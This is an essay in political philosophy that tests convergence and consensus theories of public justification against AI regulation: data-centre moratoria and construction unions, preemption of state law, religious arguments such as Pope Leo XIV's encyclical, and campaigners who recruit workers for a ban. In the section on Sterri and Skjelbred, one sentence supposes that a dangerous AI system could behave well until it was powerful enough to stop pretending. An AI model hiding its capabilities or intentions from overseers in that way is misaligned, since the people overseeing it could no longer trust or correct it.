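Electricians, plumbers and carpenters who build data centres have a reason to oppose any halt. Mills Rodrigo (2026) reports in *Why Isn't American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?* that spending on data centre construction reached a record $6.5 billion in July 2026 and accounted for all of that month's growth in non-residential construction. Spending over two years totalled more than $133 billion. Excluding data centres, private non-residential construction spending in June was nearly 8% lower than a year earlier. In Northern Virginia, the boom has brought Local 26 of the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers hundreds of apprentices and far more hours of work.

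Construction unions have been among the most active opponents of moratoria. North America's Building Trades Unions, a coalition of 14 construction unions, announced a training partnership with OpenAI in March 2026. In April it announced a labour agreement for a data centre campus that OpenAI and Oracle are building in Michigan.

Other unions disagree. Don Slaiman of Local 26 argued in August that the public should support data centres. Tyler Turner, president of the Office and Professional Employees International Union, answered that labour must unite against them because of the technology they make possible. The American Federation of Teachers takes a middle position. Its president, Randi Weingarten, appeared at an event where Sanders unveiled moratorium legislation, but she does not support a national moratorium. The union trains teachers to use AI in partnership with Microsoft, OpenAI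 and Anthropic, yet Gage lists it among the backers of a political fund that campaigns to make AI companies' money toxic. The spending figures show how much the building trades have at stake, but they don't measure how many union members are on each side.

The electrician and the office worker may both want secure jobs and fair wages. But the office worker prefers the halt to no rule because AI might replace her, while the electrician prefers no rule because the halt would immediately take work away from him. On the convergence view, his reason defeats the halt unless he has stronger reasons of his own to accept it, such as a fear that AI will eventually automate his work too.

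Almost every regulation puts somebody out of work, so critics might think this absurd. No one would let asbestos manufacturers' employees veto a ban on asbestos. But those employees have strong reasons of their own to accept the ban, because they breathe asbestos and nobody informed disputes the harm it does to them. An electrician, however, can study the evidence on data centres and still conclude that they do him much more good than harm.

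### Whether compensation could remove the objection

If the electrician objects because he would lose income, the state could offer to replace it. The federal bill would benefit him only after the halt, when new data centres would have to pay prevailing wages and use apprenticeship programmes and project labour agreements, which set terms with unions before work begins. Suppose he earns $100,000 a year building data centres and could earn $60,000 elsewhere. A two-year halt would cost him $80,000. If the new terms then raised his pay by $5,000 a year, he would need 16 years to recover his loss, and the bill doesn't limit the halt to two years.

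Direct payments would work faster, but someone has to fund them. At July's rate, companies spend about $78 billion a year building data centres. If a quarter of that were wages, replacing those wages would cost almost $20 billion a year, or about $150 per American household. The true cost would be lower because many workers would find other jobs. Even so, payments that removed the electrician's defeater would create one for a household that supported the halt to save $27 a year on electricity, because it would have little reason to accept a tax to fund them.

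Convergence theorists therefore have to ask whether tax-funded compensation can itself be publicly justified. The closest parallel in their work is Vallier's defence of *social insurance*, by which he means state provision for people who lack the goods they need to function normally as citizens. It includes unemployment and disability insurance, health insurance and old-age pensions. Vallier thinks even conservatives and libertarians have sufficient reason to accept it.

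He gives three arguments. Everyone is worse off without food, shelter and health care, and even people who have them now may fear losing them. Many people are poor through misfortunes they could not control, and leaving them in poverty is unjust. A welfare state also helps sustain trust in government, because it spreads the gains from growth and narrows the gap between rich and poor, a gap often associated with corruption.

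People whose reasons the convergence view is supposed to respect object to each argument. People differ in how much risk they are willing to bear. They can choose how much private insurance to buy, but taxpayers have to fund the level of cover the state chooses. An entrepreneur who likes risk may feel this imposes a more cautious person's values on her. Others accept a duty to help the poor but think that charities do it better, or that able-bodied people should have to work for benefits. Congress attached work requirements to family welfare payments in 1996 partly because many voters held that last view. The evidence on trust is also mixed, since a badly targeted programme can make people trust the government less.

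Vallier can answer that these people object to particular schemes but would still prefer a modest safety net to none. That is plausible for a very basic safety net, since hardly anyone would rather risk starving than pay a small tax. But if several schemes are better than none, people must choose among them politically, and those who lose may try to replace the chosen scheme as soon as they have the votes. The electrician would be giving up work now in return for payments that the next Congress might cut.

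Even if Vallier is right, his argument justifies replacing much less than the electrician is losing. Social insurance protects people from falling below what they need, and a man whose income drops from $100,000 a year to $60,000 still has enough. To justify replacing the whole loss, a convergence theorist would need a different principle, perhaps that the state should pay people for what it takes from them in the public interest, as it pays a farmer whose land it needs for a road. The analogy is imperfect because the electrician's future contracts, unlike the farmer's land, were never his property.

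The money might instead come from a levy on companies that already own data centres. A halt would make their data centres more valuable by preventing rivals from building new ones, so they might prefer a halt with a levy to no rule at all. They would do so only if they expected to gain more from the shortage than they lost through the levy and the ban on upgrades.

Compensation works better when developers pay the neighbours. Under a *community benefits agreement*, a developer makes binding promises to a town in return for its support. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Guide to Better Data Center Policy for Local Governments* (2026) analyses eight signed agreements. A developer can reduce noise and strain on water supplies, or compensate neighbours for them, so a good agreement may give a neighbour sufficient reason to drop his support for a halt. A developer could not similarly compensate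 a safety advocate who thinks the model might kill everyone.

### Why it is easier to block a rule than to make one

Many of the people who disagree about when to lift a halt agree that Congress should not stop states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House passed a large tax and spending bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state and local restrictions on AI. Overriding state law with federal law in this way is called *preemption*. The bill's definition of an AI system included hardware. The progressive advocacy group Center for American Progress Action argues in *Almost Every House Republican Voted To Block State and Local Governments' Ability* that the ban would therefore have covered restrictions on data centres. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI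 Rulebook* (2026).

The opponents had little else in common. Eric Lucero, a Minnesota state senator, said he believed in states' rights (Minnesota Star Tribune, *Federal proposal to bar state AI regulations hits bipartisan resistance in Minnesota*, 2025). An opinion article at Fox News defended state laws such as Tennessee's, which protects musicians from AI copies of their voices. In a letter published by Friends of the Earth, environmentalists objected to data centres' pollution and water use. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, wanted to preserve privacy and anti-discrimination laws. In another letter, Demand Progress (2025) and many other organisations, representing people from school superintendents to actors, acknowledged that they would disagree about other parts of the bill, but wrote that "when it comes to this provision, we are united".

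The groups could oppose preemption without agreeing on what to do instead. Making a law would have been harder, because they would have had to find one that all of them preferred to no rule. If six groups would each accept a typical proposal with a probability of 0.7, independently of one another, the chance that all six accept it is 0.7⁶, or about 12%.

Leaving things as they were also suited the opponents because each could still pursue their preferred plan. Without preemption, the musician could keep Tennessee's law, the environmentalist could seek a halt in New York, and the believer in states' rights could leave both decisions to the states. A national law on AI would have forced them to choose among those plans.

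The 99 to 1 vote probably overstates the agreement, because a senator who liked the provision had little to gain by defending it once it was clearly going to lose. Still, the ACLU notes that 17 Republican governors also opposed it, and the resistance continued. When Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a new proposal in June 2026, more than 200 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against preemption, according to Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026).

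People with different reasons sometimes make laws together, usually by combining measures so that each group gets something. The House had passed the ten-year ban as part of a much larger bill, but the ban collapsed when senators voted on it separately. BAAJA, a more successful example, speeds up permits for solar farms and power lines, which clean energy companies wanted, and for gas pipelines, which fossil fuel companies wanted. Blum (2026) reports in *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth* that business and union groups praised it. But most environmental groups opposed it, and it passed by only 62 to 33 in the Senate and 249 to 176 in the House.

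Such a bargain is weak evidence of public justification. Gaus allows lawmakers to justify measures together only when the measures affect one another, as a power line and the solar farm it serves do. If a solar developer accepts an unrelated pipeline to get her power line, she may have sufficient reason to vote for the whole bill, but that does not show that the state has justified the pipeline to her.

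Defeating preemption did not justify any state's AI laws. Preemption would have freed developers from some coercive rules, so the senators who stopped it preserved the states' power to coerce. On the convergence view, a state still has to justify each rule it makes with that power.

### Whether local choice helps

If so few national rules can satisfy everybody, it may be better to let each town make its own. Suppose the residents of one town all prefer a ban on data centres to no rule, while an electrician in another town prefers no rule to any restriction. His objection defeats a national ban, but if the towns decide separately, the first can have its ban without imposing it on him. Local choice also reduces the number of people who might have a defeater for each rule. If one adult in ten million had a defeater, a national law would almost certainly fail, but a town of 5,000 adults would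 have a 99.95% chance of containing no such person.

If one adult in a thousand has a defeater, the chance that a town of 5,000 adults has none is 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or less than 1%. Real objectors are much more common than that. Even a town that votes heavily for a ban may include a farmer who wants to sell his land to a developer. He can leave the town more easily than he could leave the country, but the ban would still apply to his land.

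Local choice also makes it hard to justify a ban to the developer. She may live a thousand miles from Granville, but its ban applies to her if she wants to build there, so the town owes her a justification too. Its best answer is that she can build somewhere else. That answer becomes weaker as more towns adopt bans. If every town did, together they would impose a national ban without having justified one to the nation.

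Many local governments also lack the power to decide whether to accept data centres. The National Association of Counties' *County leaders push for a voice in data center regulation authority* (2026) reports that officials in West Virginia and Texas have limited authority over data centres, though residents still hold them responsible. Some of the politicians proposing laws to protect local choice had voted for the House bill with the ten-year ban. One of them, Tom Barrett of Michigan, introduced the *Protecting Local Control of Data Centers Act*, which would forbid the federal government to override local zoning of data centres on non-federal land. Another, Rob Bresnahan of Pennsylvania, wrote a bill that would limit companies' ability to sue towns that reject data centres, according to Axios' *Congress wants in on the data center backlash* (2026).

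Whether BAAJA reduces local choice is disputed. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026) says it preempts the few powers that local, state and tribal authorities have over large technology companies. Kircher and Cha make the narrower claim that it removes opportunities existing environmental laws gave residents to comment on where data centres go. Heatmap News' *What the Permitting Bill Says About Data Centers* (2026) concludes that the law is neither wholly good nor wholly bad for the industry. Its main provisions change permits, environmental reviews and lawsuits, so it is very different from the 2025 attempt to forbid state and local AI rules outright. But a town that relied on a federal review to delay a project may lose its best means of doing so, even if its zoning powers are intact.

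Local decisions make sense when people object to local effects. Noise stops within a few miles, so the people who hear it can reasonably decide whether to accept it. But electricity costs spread across a regional grid, and a household may pay for upgrades that serve a data centre in another county. A dangerous model threatens everyone, wherever its developer trains it. The safety advocate therefore needs at least a national rule. The moratorium bill would give her one, overruling towns such as Harwood, whose voters sided with the industry. The bill would let communities approve or reject data centres only after the halt ends.

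A compromise in Congress would set a national minimum and let states add to it. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026, with a clause barring states from imposing some new duties on developers of the largest models. In November, according to Broadband Breakfast, Trahan released an outline that would preserve state laws more protective than the federal one. On the convergence view, the federal minimum would have to be justified to everyone in the country, while a stricter state law would have to be justified only to the people subject to it.

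That second group may be larger than the state's population. A ban on data centres in Granville restricts building only there, but a developer who sells one model nationwide may have to redesign it for everybody to satisfy the strictest state. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law despite a similar complaint from the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents technology companies. It had asked him in May 2026 to veto the law, warning of "a fragmented regulatory environment".

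## Religious reasons for restricting AI, and whether they can support law

Someone who objects to a data centre's noise or its effect on her electricity bill can point to measurements that anyone can check. Believers who want to restrict AI often have such reasons too, but some of their reasons depend on scripture or church teaching. The consensus and convergence views differ on whether reasons that depend on religion can support a law.

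### What the Pope has asked for

The best-known religious argument about AI is *Magnifica Humanitas: On Safeguarding the Human Person in the Time of Artificial Intelligence*, Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical (a papal letter on Church teaching). He signed it on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, in which Leo XIII defended workers during the Industrial Revolution. Soon after his election in 2025, Leo XIV told the cardinals that he had chosen his name partly because of *Rerum Novarum*, and that AI posed new challenges for human dignity, justice and labour.

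St. Louis Review's *Vatican news* reports that when Leo presented the encyclical on 25 May, he said "very troubling voices" had warned him of autonomous weapons beyond effective human governance. He said his conversations with industry leaders had convinced him that AI "needs to be disarmed". PBS's *Pope calls for robust regulation of AI in manifesto* (2026) notes that a co-founder of Anthropic also spoke at the launch.

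In remarks quoted by National Catholic Reporter, Leo said that sound legislation should protect users from exploitation, preserve their privacy and ensure transparency, while encouraging "scientific and technological creativity". He also wants independent oversight, so that no single ideology or interest dictates the values in AI systems.

Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* reports that on 30 October the Pope gave AI scientists five points to consider. He warned that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility for what those systems do, and said that humans must oversee decisions about life, freedom and the use of force. Associated Press' *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional* (2026) reports that he thinks the most urgent task is to identify international institutions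 that can put ethical principles into practice.

None of these demands would ban advanced AI. In the earlier example of six citizens, a Catholic who agreed with all the demands could support either audits or licensing. The religious citizen in that example went further than Leo's call for regulation and wanted a ban, because she thought nobody should build artificial minds.

The demands do rest on a religious view of what human beings are. Catholics believe that people have dignity because God created them in his image. John Paul II applied this belief to work in *Laborem Exercens* (1981), arguing that work gets its value mainly from the person who does it, and that people share in God's creative activity by working. A carpenter who accepted this could think he had lost something when a machine replaced him, even if the state replaced his wages in full.

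### Believers who reason differently

Evangelical Protestants have drawn other conclusions from the same belief. In 2019 the Ethics and Religious Liberty Commission, the public policy arm of the Southern Baptist Convention, published *Artificial Intelligence: An Evangelical Statement of Principles*, which cites Bible verses to support each article. Its signatories deny that technology should ever have the worth or moral agency of a human being. But they also say they do not fear the future, because nothing people create can thwart God's plan.

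A believer who is sure that God will not let machines destroy humanity has less reason than an atheist to accept a ban meant to prevent extinction. She may still want laws against lesser harms, and the signatories do want the public to help shape AI policy.

Other believers oppose restrictions outright. The investor Peter Thiel, a Christian, told *The New York Times* in June 2025 that the Antichrist might take over the world by talking constantly about existential risk and the need for regulation. A gentler religious objection could start from Leo's own statement, in November 2025, that technological innovation can be a way of participating in God's act of creation. An engineer who believed this might regard her research as a calling and a ban on it as an order to disobey God.

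### Which arguments a non-believer can assess

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who heard the October address, endorses all five of Leo's points in *Report from the Vatican* (2026). In the first, which Marcus quotes at length, Leo refers to two paragraphs of the encyclical and argues that people have a responsibility to "guide, change and, when necessary, reject" applications of AI. A non-believer can assess most of the passage's four claims.

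| Claim | Can a non-believer assess it? |
|---|---|
| The future of AI depends on human choices | Yes, from the history of other technologies |
| People must guide AI and sometimes reject its uses | Yes, since most moral outlooks hold people responsible for what they make |
| Those who see AI as a race risk forgetting the people left behind | Yes, by asking who gains and who loses |
| The decisive question is what purpose AI should serve | Partly, since anyone can ask the question but Leo's answer depends on what he thinks human beings are for |

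Human dignity is harder to classify, because many people with no religion also believe in it. A Kantian thinks that people have dignity because they can reason and govern themselves by moral principles. She and a Catholic can agree today that no machine has dignity. But if a future machine could reason as people do, the Kantian might have to grant it dignity, while the Catholic could still deny that God had made it in his image. They would discover that they had been using one word for two ideas, much as Bryan and Elizabeth did in Sudarshan's example about nationalisation.

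### Rawls's proviso

Consensus theorists do not require believers to keep their faith out of politics altogether. In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, Rawls let people introduce religious or secular doctrines into political debate at any time, provided that someone in due course presents public reasons sufficient to support whatever the doctrines are said to support. He called this condition the *proviso*. He thought people would have to work out in practice how soon the public reasons must follow and who must give them.

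The proviso does not restrict the Pope, because Rawls applied public reason mainly to judges, officials and candidates, and excluded what he called the background culture, which includes churches and universities. But it would restrict many of the people Leo XIV hopes to influence, including legislators. In his August 2026 *Address to Participants in the Meeting* of the International Catholic Legislators Network, he described their theme of human dignity and AI as one of the defining questions of the age.

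Suppose one of these legislators introduces a bill with two clauses. The first makes developers pay for harm that their AI systems cause. The second forbids the state from ever recognising an AI system as a legal person. She defends both by quoting the Pope, who said in the October address that machines are instruments and not persons, according to InfoVaticana's *León XIV advierte sobre la inteligencia artificial* (2026).

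She can easily satisfy the proviso for the first clause, since people of any faith or none want compensation when a product injures them. Leo's point about responsibility also gives her a public reason for part of the second. If an AI system were a legal person, its developer might leave it liable for damages it could not pay, as the owners of a bankrupt company can do. But companies are legal persons too, and courts can still hold directors personally liable for some wrongs. A legislature could write similar rules for AI systems, so the argument about responsibility does not show that the state should refuse them personhood forever.

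The belief that only God can create a person would support a permanent refusal, but it is not a public reason. The legislator therefore has sufficient public reasons only for the first clause and perhaps a temporary version of the second. The proviso is stricter than it first appears, because she cannot satisfy it with a public reason that supports only part of her law.

On the convergence view, her faith gives her sufficient reason to accept both clauses, and nobody has to restate it in secular terms. Everyone else needs sufficient reason too. An atheist who thinks a future machine might be conscious could prefer having no rule to denying such a machine rights forever. If so, he has a defeater for the second clause. Convergence and consensus theorists would both reject that clause in this case, but the convergence theorist would drop the objection if nobody like the atheist existed, while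 the consensus theorist would still ask for a public reason.

### What voters may support

Many consensus theorists also say that ordinary citizens have a *duty of restraint*, meaning they should not support laws for which they have only religious reasons. Critics such as Nicholas Wolterstorff, a Christian philosopher, reply that this forces believers to act against their deepest convictions and burdens them more than it burdens secular people. Billingham, in *Consensus, Convergence, Restraint, and Religion*, a review of Vallier's book *Liberal Politics and Public Faith* (2014), finds a stalemate. People think the burden is worth its benefits if they already want laws to rest on shared reasons, and otherwise see it as a decisive objection to the duty.

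Vallier drops the duty for ordinary citizens and keeps it for legislators and judges. One voter hardly ever changes the result, so her restraint would do little to prevent an unjustified law. He also thinks that a legislature is more likely to pass justified laws if citizens tell it all their reasons. A Catholic may therefore campaign for a ban on advanced AI entirely on religious grounds, even if she knows that other people have defeaters. (Whether a secular campaigner may use her religious arguments without believing them is a separate question.)

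Confining restraint to officials does not distinguish convergence from consensus as much as Vallier suggests. As Billingham points out, a consensus theorist could do the same on the same grounds. Others think that restraint matters for its own sake. Lister holds that citizens create a kind of civic friendship by justifying laws to one another with shared reasons. If convergence theorists also valued restraint as a form of respect, they might have to adopt a demanding duty. Under that duty, the Catholic campaigner would have to stop supporting the ban as soon as she believed that the patient, who hopes AI will find her a cure, had a defeater for it.

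If officials owe restraint because of their influence, as Vallier argues, it is also not obvious why some religious leaders owe none. The Pope holds no legislative office in the countries where Catholics vote, but he addresses about 1.4 billion Catholics and may affect far more votes than a junior member of a parliament. Vallier could answer that the Pope only persuades people and a legislator still has to decide, so the duty falls on the last person who can stop an unjustified law.

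### Why a religious reason can block a law but not justify one

Gaus and Vallier argued in *The Roles of Religious Conviction in a Publicly Justified Polity* (2009) that a religious reason may defeat a law but can never by itself justify one to the whole public. This follows from the convergence test, which a law passes only if every citizen ranks it above having no rule. A Catholic's faith can settle only her own ranking. That is enough to defeat a law, but never enough to justify one in a country that includes atheists. The same is true of secular reasons that others do not share, such as a longtermist's concern for the far future.

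On the consensus view, a purely religious reason neither justifies a law nor defeats one. Convergence therefore seems more favorable to believers, and Vallier presents it that way. He would grant many more religious exemptions from law, and he thinks the state can justify a schooling system to everyone only if it gives parents vouchers for private schools. A parent who believed that only a human should form a child's character could use such a voucher to avoid a school with AI tutors.

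But Billingham calls convergence a double-edged sword for believers, because other people's defeaters may block laws that believers think justice requires. Some of these laws, possibly including a ban on making autonomous weapons, would pass on the consensus view. Supporters of the ban can offer accessible reasons, such as the difficulty of holding anyone responsible when a machine kills the wrong person, so a majority could enact it. On the convergence view, a citizen who thought his country would lose a war without such weapons could defeat the ban.

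The asymmetry therefore helps a believer who wants to keep AI out of her own life much more than one who wants to stop other people from building it. It may even help opponents of a ban. If the engineer who regards her research as a calling prefers no rule to a ban, her faith defeats the ban, even though the Catholic's faith supports it. Vallier's usual remedy is to exempt the objector, but exempting the engineer would undermine the ban.

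Some believers may reject the convergence view on theological grounds. Billingham notes that many might think it stops rulers from fulfilling a God-given mandate to do justice, and that Vallier would need to engage with theology to show otherwise. A Christian who thinks God charged governments with protecting human life could hardly accept that one programmer may veto a safety law. Her reasons for and against each law would still count, because Vallier does not require citizens to accept the convergence view first.

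### Boettcher's objection and Vallier's reply

In *Against the Asymmetric Convergence Model of Public Justification* (2015), James Boettcher, a philosopher who favours a more traditional account of public reason, criticises the asymmetry. He objects that the model accepts a wider range of reasons as decisive defeaters and depends on a central but ambiguous presumption against coercion.

On a modest reading, the presumption only requires anyone who wants to coerce people to give good reasons. Supporters of safety tests can point to evidence that an untested AI model might help someone make a weapon. On a stronger reading, the presumption rules out a law unless every citizen's own standards favour it. The engineer's sense of vocation could block the tests only on this stronger reading. Her neighbours would then live with a greater risk because of her belief, even though they have no common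 standards for assessing it.

Vallier's *In Defense of the Asymmetric Convergence Model of Public Justification* (2017) replies to Boettcher. His broader case for giving defeaters so much power, in his 2014 book, rests on integrity, which he defines as being true to one's character, projects, plans and beliefs. Imprisoning the engineer for following her calling attacks her integrity, whereas declining to pass the Catholic's ban does not attack the Catholic's, because she remains free to live by her own beliefs. She may regret that the law falls short of what she considers just, but Vallier does not count this as a loss of integrity.

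Billingham thinks Vallier is probably right to define integrity this narrowly, since nobody can expect all of a diverse society to match her ideals. He adds that the definition is contestable, and that some believers think integrity includes living under laws that reflect their values.

Even on the narrow definition, the argument works better for schools than for superintelligence. If the state leaves a religious parent alone, she can educate her children as she believes she should. A believer who wants nobody to build artificial minds can refuse to build or use one, but if others build a superintelligence, she has to live in a world that contains it. If it takes over the work she regards as her calling, or kills her, she will lose her projects as surely as the engineer in prison has. Vallier could still say that the state had respected her integrity, because the state would not have taken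 her projects from her. But that reply works only if the state alone owes her a justification, and a developer's power to endanger everyone is a reason to doubt that.

### Is intelligibility too weak a filter?

The convergence view admits any intelligible reason, even one based on apocalyptic beliefs. In the Book of Revelation, a beast gives an image the power to speak and has anyone who refuses to worship the image killed. Suppose a woman believes this image is advanced AI and therefore supports a ban. Her atheist neighbour finds the idea absurd, but he can follow her reasoning from the text to the ban, so her reason is intelligible. Admitting her reason does little harm, because it justifies the ban only to her.

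A man in her congregation reads the same book and welcomes AI because he expects it to cause a catastrophe that will bring about Christ's return. He would therefore rather have no rule than any restriction. His reason is as intelligible as hers, but it would defeat audits, licensing and a ban for everybody.

Convergence theorists have two ways to resist this. The first is to use moderate idealisation to correct his reasoning. The Gospel of Matthew says that nobody knows the day or the hour of the end, and someone who accepts its authority might realise on reflection that he should not try to hasten the end. But then a philosopher or an official has to decide what a citizen's scripture implies, which is an odd role for a liberal state. The citizen might also reply that he is only declining to stand in God's way.

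They could instead say that he lacks the good will Gaus requires, because he would let his neighbours die for an event they do not expect. This seems right if he is indifferent to them. But if he sincerely believes that the catastrophe would save their souls, he is in the same position as the person Bostrom persuades to risk everyone's life for the chance of a longer one. Both think the gamble is good for other people, so it is hard to exclude one for bad will without excluding the other.

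Consensus theorists can exclude his prediction more easily. It is not a reason by any standards of evidence that citizens share, so it counts neither for nor against a law. Consensus theorists would exclude the woman's reason too, but she loses little, because many accessible reasons support restrictions on AI.

The common standards are hard to specify. Vallier argues that requirements of accessibility exclude either too many reasons or too few, an argument that Billingham traces to Christopher Eberle. If the standards include trusting the testimony of reliable witnesses, a Christian can say that she trusts the apostles, and her faith meets the standards. If only claims that scientists can test are allowed, the standards exclude the belief that all people are equal, which no experiment supports and on which the theory depends. Billingham finds these problems compelling and thinks consensus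 theorists have not answered them adequately.

A stricter filter would also leave some apocalyptic arguments mostly intact. Without the Antichrist, Thiel's argument is still a warning that fear of AI could lead people to accept a tyrannical world government. An atheist can assess that warning by asking how much power a global regulator would need and who could remove it.

A theorist might try a mixed standard, under which intelligible reasons can justify laws but only accessible ones can defeat them. The man who welcomes catastrophe could then no longer defeat a restriction on AI. But a religious pacifist could no longer defeat a law conscripting him, and convergence theorists adopted their view largely to protect people like him. They could preserve his objection by requiring accessible reasons only for objections to laws that protect other people's lives and would fail if the state exempted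 even one objector, as a ban on superintelligence might. The engineer's religious objection then could not defeat the law that affects her most.

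## Labour reasons and sincerity: enlisting workers for a ban on advanced AI

A religious campaigner who opposes AI on scriptural grounds usually believes the reasons she gives. A campaigner who mainly fears human extinction may be tempted to talk to workers about their jobs instead, because the threat of unemployment may persuade people who are unmoved by talk of extinction. If she doubts that their jobs are in danger, she would be giving them a reason she does not believe.

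In *Automation and its Discontents*, Sterri and Skjelbred (2025, *Philosophy of AI*) propose a campaign that raises this problem. They want a lasting ban on research into advanced AI to prevent an existential catastrophe, and they think unrest over automation could bring about such a ban.

### Why unrest and not accidents

Sterri and Skjelbred start from an argument by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, who think preventing AI accidents may backfire. People are unlikely to support a ban until they have seen AI do serious harm, so engineers who prevent accidents may leave the public complacent. Cappelen and his colleagues suggest it might be better to let accidents happen and use them to argue for a ban.

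Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that accidents would build enough support for a ban. If a system killed a few people, companies could call the fault a glitch and promise to fix it. If an accident came close to destroying humanity, it might be too late to regain control. A useful accident would have to fall between these extremes, and it might never happen, because a dangerous system could behave well until it was powerful enough to stop pretending. Campaigners who relied on an accident would also face a moral objection, because they would be letting people come to serious harm for a ban that may never pass and may not be necessary.

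Mass unemployment would be harder to dismiss as a glitch. If AI replaced workers quickly, they would need time to find new jobs and retrain, and some would not bother to retrain because they would expect AI to take the new job before they had learned it. Sterri and Skjelbred expect anger like the Luddites' and expect unions to find allies among small businesses facing ruin. Because unemployment would rise in many countries at once, labour movements could jointly press their governments for a global ban. Workers would be defending their jobs and would protect humanity from extinction only "incidentally".

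The plan depends on automation happening quickly. If it came slowly, new jobs would appear, governments would calm people with small concessions, and those who lost their jobs might blame themselves for not learning new skills. Sterri and Skjelbred write that "workers need to feel the pain to rise to the occasion", and therefore suggest that campaigners might, in the short run, support faster automation and oppose policies that soften its effects, such as labour protections, taxes on the use of AI and a universal basic income.

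Dangerous AI might arrive before the unemployment does, since building a very capable model may be easier than putting it to work across the economy. Sterri and Skjelbred answer that investors will pay for the next model only if they expect a profit, so companies must keep selling products, and automation should therefore come before dangerous AI. But investors sometimes fund a company for years on the promise of distant profits. If they do so with AI, developers could build dangerous systems while most people still had their jobs.

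The unrest could also backfire. Sterri and Skjelbred acknowledge that mass unemployment might bring authoritarian governments to power, making international cooperation on a ban less likely, and might give skilled, angry people a motive to misuse AI. They reply that campaigners would struggle to build a coalition against AI before workers felt threatened.

### Quong's sincerity requirement

Jonathan Quong, who defends the consensus view, thinks that people owe one another sincerity when they argue about laws. Tyndal (2019), in *Public Reason, Non-Public Reasons, and the Accessibility Requirement*, sets out Quong's principle. A person *A* may endorse a proposal *X* only if she meets three conditions in relation to a fellow citizen *B*, who must meet the same conditions in relation to her:

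1. She reasonably believes that her own support for *X* is justified.
2. She reasonably believes that support for *X* is justified in *B*'s case as well.
3. In politics, the only arguments for *X* that *A* offers *B* are ones she reasonably believes *B* would be justified in accepting.

Quong defends the principle because it separates public reasoning from manipulation and sustains a kind of civic friendship, in which citizens respect one another as free and equal.

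He then uses the principle against the convergence view. Suppose an atheist longtermist supports a ban for the sake of people in the far future, and a religious citizen supports it because he believes that only God may create minds. The longtermist thinks his reason is false. Quong holds that a justification needs sound premises as well as good reasoning, so she must conclude that the religious citizen is not justified in endorsing the ban, and she fails the second condition. If the religious citizen thinks that merely possible people have no claims on anyone, he fails it too. So although both want the ban, neither can sincerely endorse it.

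### Billingham's defence

Billingham, in *Convergence Justifications Within Political Liberalism*, accepts that citizens should be sincere but disagrees with Quong about what it takes for someone to be justified. In one of his examples, Charles does not eat pork because he accepts the authority of the Torah. Deborah rejects that authority but can see that Charles has a reason to avoid pork. Similarly, the evidence Aristotle had justified his false belief that the sun went round the earth.

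Billingham calls a law *openly justified* to someone when it follows from her beliefs and values after moderate idealisation. An atheist can sincerely believe that a ban is openly justified to her religious neighbour. Billingham also relaxes Quong's second condition, because nobody can know whether a law is justified to each of millions of people. In his version, *A* meets the condition unless *A* believes that the law cannot be justified to *B*.

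Quong objects that this makes justification relative to each person, and many reasonable people deny that it is relative. *Accessibility, Pluralism, and Honesty* sides with Quong on other grounds but finds this objection weak, because a Catholic and an atheist can each believe that their own view is true for everybody and still follow the other's reasoning.

Billingham does set a limit. It would be disrespectful to justify a law to someone today by appealing to his belief that the sun goes round the earth, because he could easily learn that the belief is false. The same applies whenever a speaker knows that another person's reason depends on false information.

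Quong's argument is strongest on questions of fact, and Billingham's is strongest on questions of value. Whether AI will take a truck driver's job does not depend on the driver's outlook, so a campaigner who thinks it won't should not tell him that it will. But if the driver takes pride in his work, a campaigner who would gladly stop working herself can still see that this gives him a reason to protect his job. Most labour reasons combine a forecast about automation with a view of what the job is worth. A campaigner need not share the driver's view, but she should be honest about the forecast.

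### Three campaigners and a truck driver

Suppose that three campaigners, Anna, Beth and Clara, all support a ban because they fear extinction, and each talks to a truck driver called Joe about his job. Let *q* be the chance that AI will take Joe's job if there is no ban, *L* what he would lose if it did, and *C* what the ban would cost him in other ways, such as dearer goods. If he considers nothing else, he will prefer the ban to having no rule only if

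*qL* > *C*.

If *L* is $40,000 a year and *C* is $5,000, he will prefer the ban only if he puts *q* above one in eight.

Anna believes, on good evidence, that *q* is 50%, and tells Joe so. Without a ban, his expected loss is $20,000 a year, so he has a reason to support one. Anna is campaigning mainly for another reason, but she still meets Quong's conditions, because they require her to believe that Joe would be justified in accepting her argument, and she does.

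A strict consensus theorist might still object to Anna's forecast. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rawls wanted citizens who argue about fundamental political questions to rely on widely accepted truths and avoid elaborate, disputed economic theories. Sterri and Skjelbred acknowledge that economists disagree about how AI will affect jobs and wages in the long run. But Rawls's rule would also exclude many forecasts of extinction, so Anna could hardly argue for the ban at all.

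Anna could mislead Joe in another way, by letting him think that she wants the ban to last as long as he does. Sterri and Skjelbred say that reliable methods of making AI safe would be much more desirable than a blanket ban, and they hope that safety research will continue until governments can lift the ban. A safe superintelligence could still drive Joe's truck, so he might lose his job once that happened. Sterri and Skjelbred suggest that AI may not cause mass unemployment by then, but they do not explain why safer AI would be less able to do people's jobs, so Anna ought to tell Joe when she would lift the ban.

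Beth thinks *q* is only 5% but tells Joe it is 50%. By her own estimate, his expected loss is $2,000, which is less than the ban would cost him. She is therefore offering him an argument she believes he would be wrong to accept, which clearly violates Quong's third condition.

The result is less obvious under Billingham's version, because his conditions concern which laws a person may support, not the arguments she uses. If Beth believes that the ban can be justified to Joe by his interest in staying alive, these conditions allow her to support it. But Billingham adopts the requirement in order to prevent manipulation, and Beth manipulates Joe by giving him a belief that she thinks is false.

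Tyndal also condemns Beth, although he rejects Quong's principle as too strong. He thinks people who propose a law for reasons others don't share are merely explaining themselves, which is very different from demanding that others obey. He would forbid only manipulation. In his example, Ari knows that Sky's beliefs are badly formed and support a proposal only through faulty inferences, but he keeps encouraging her to make those inferences. Ari treats Sky as someone to persuade by any means necessary, and Beth treats Joe the same way.

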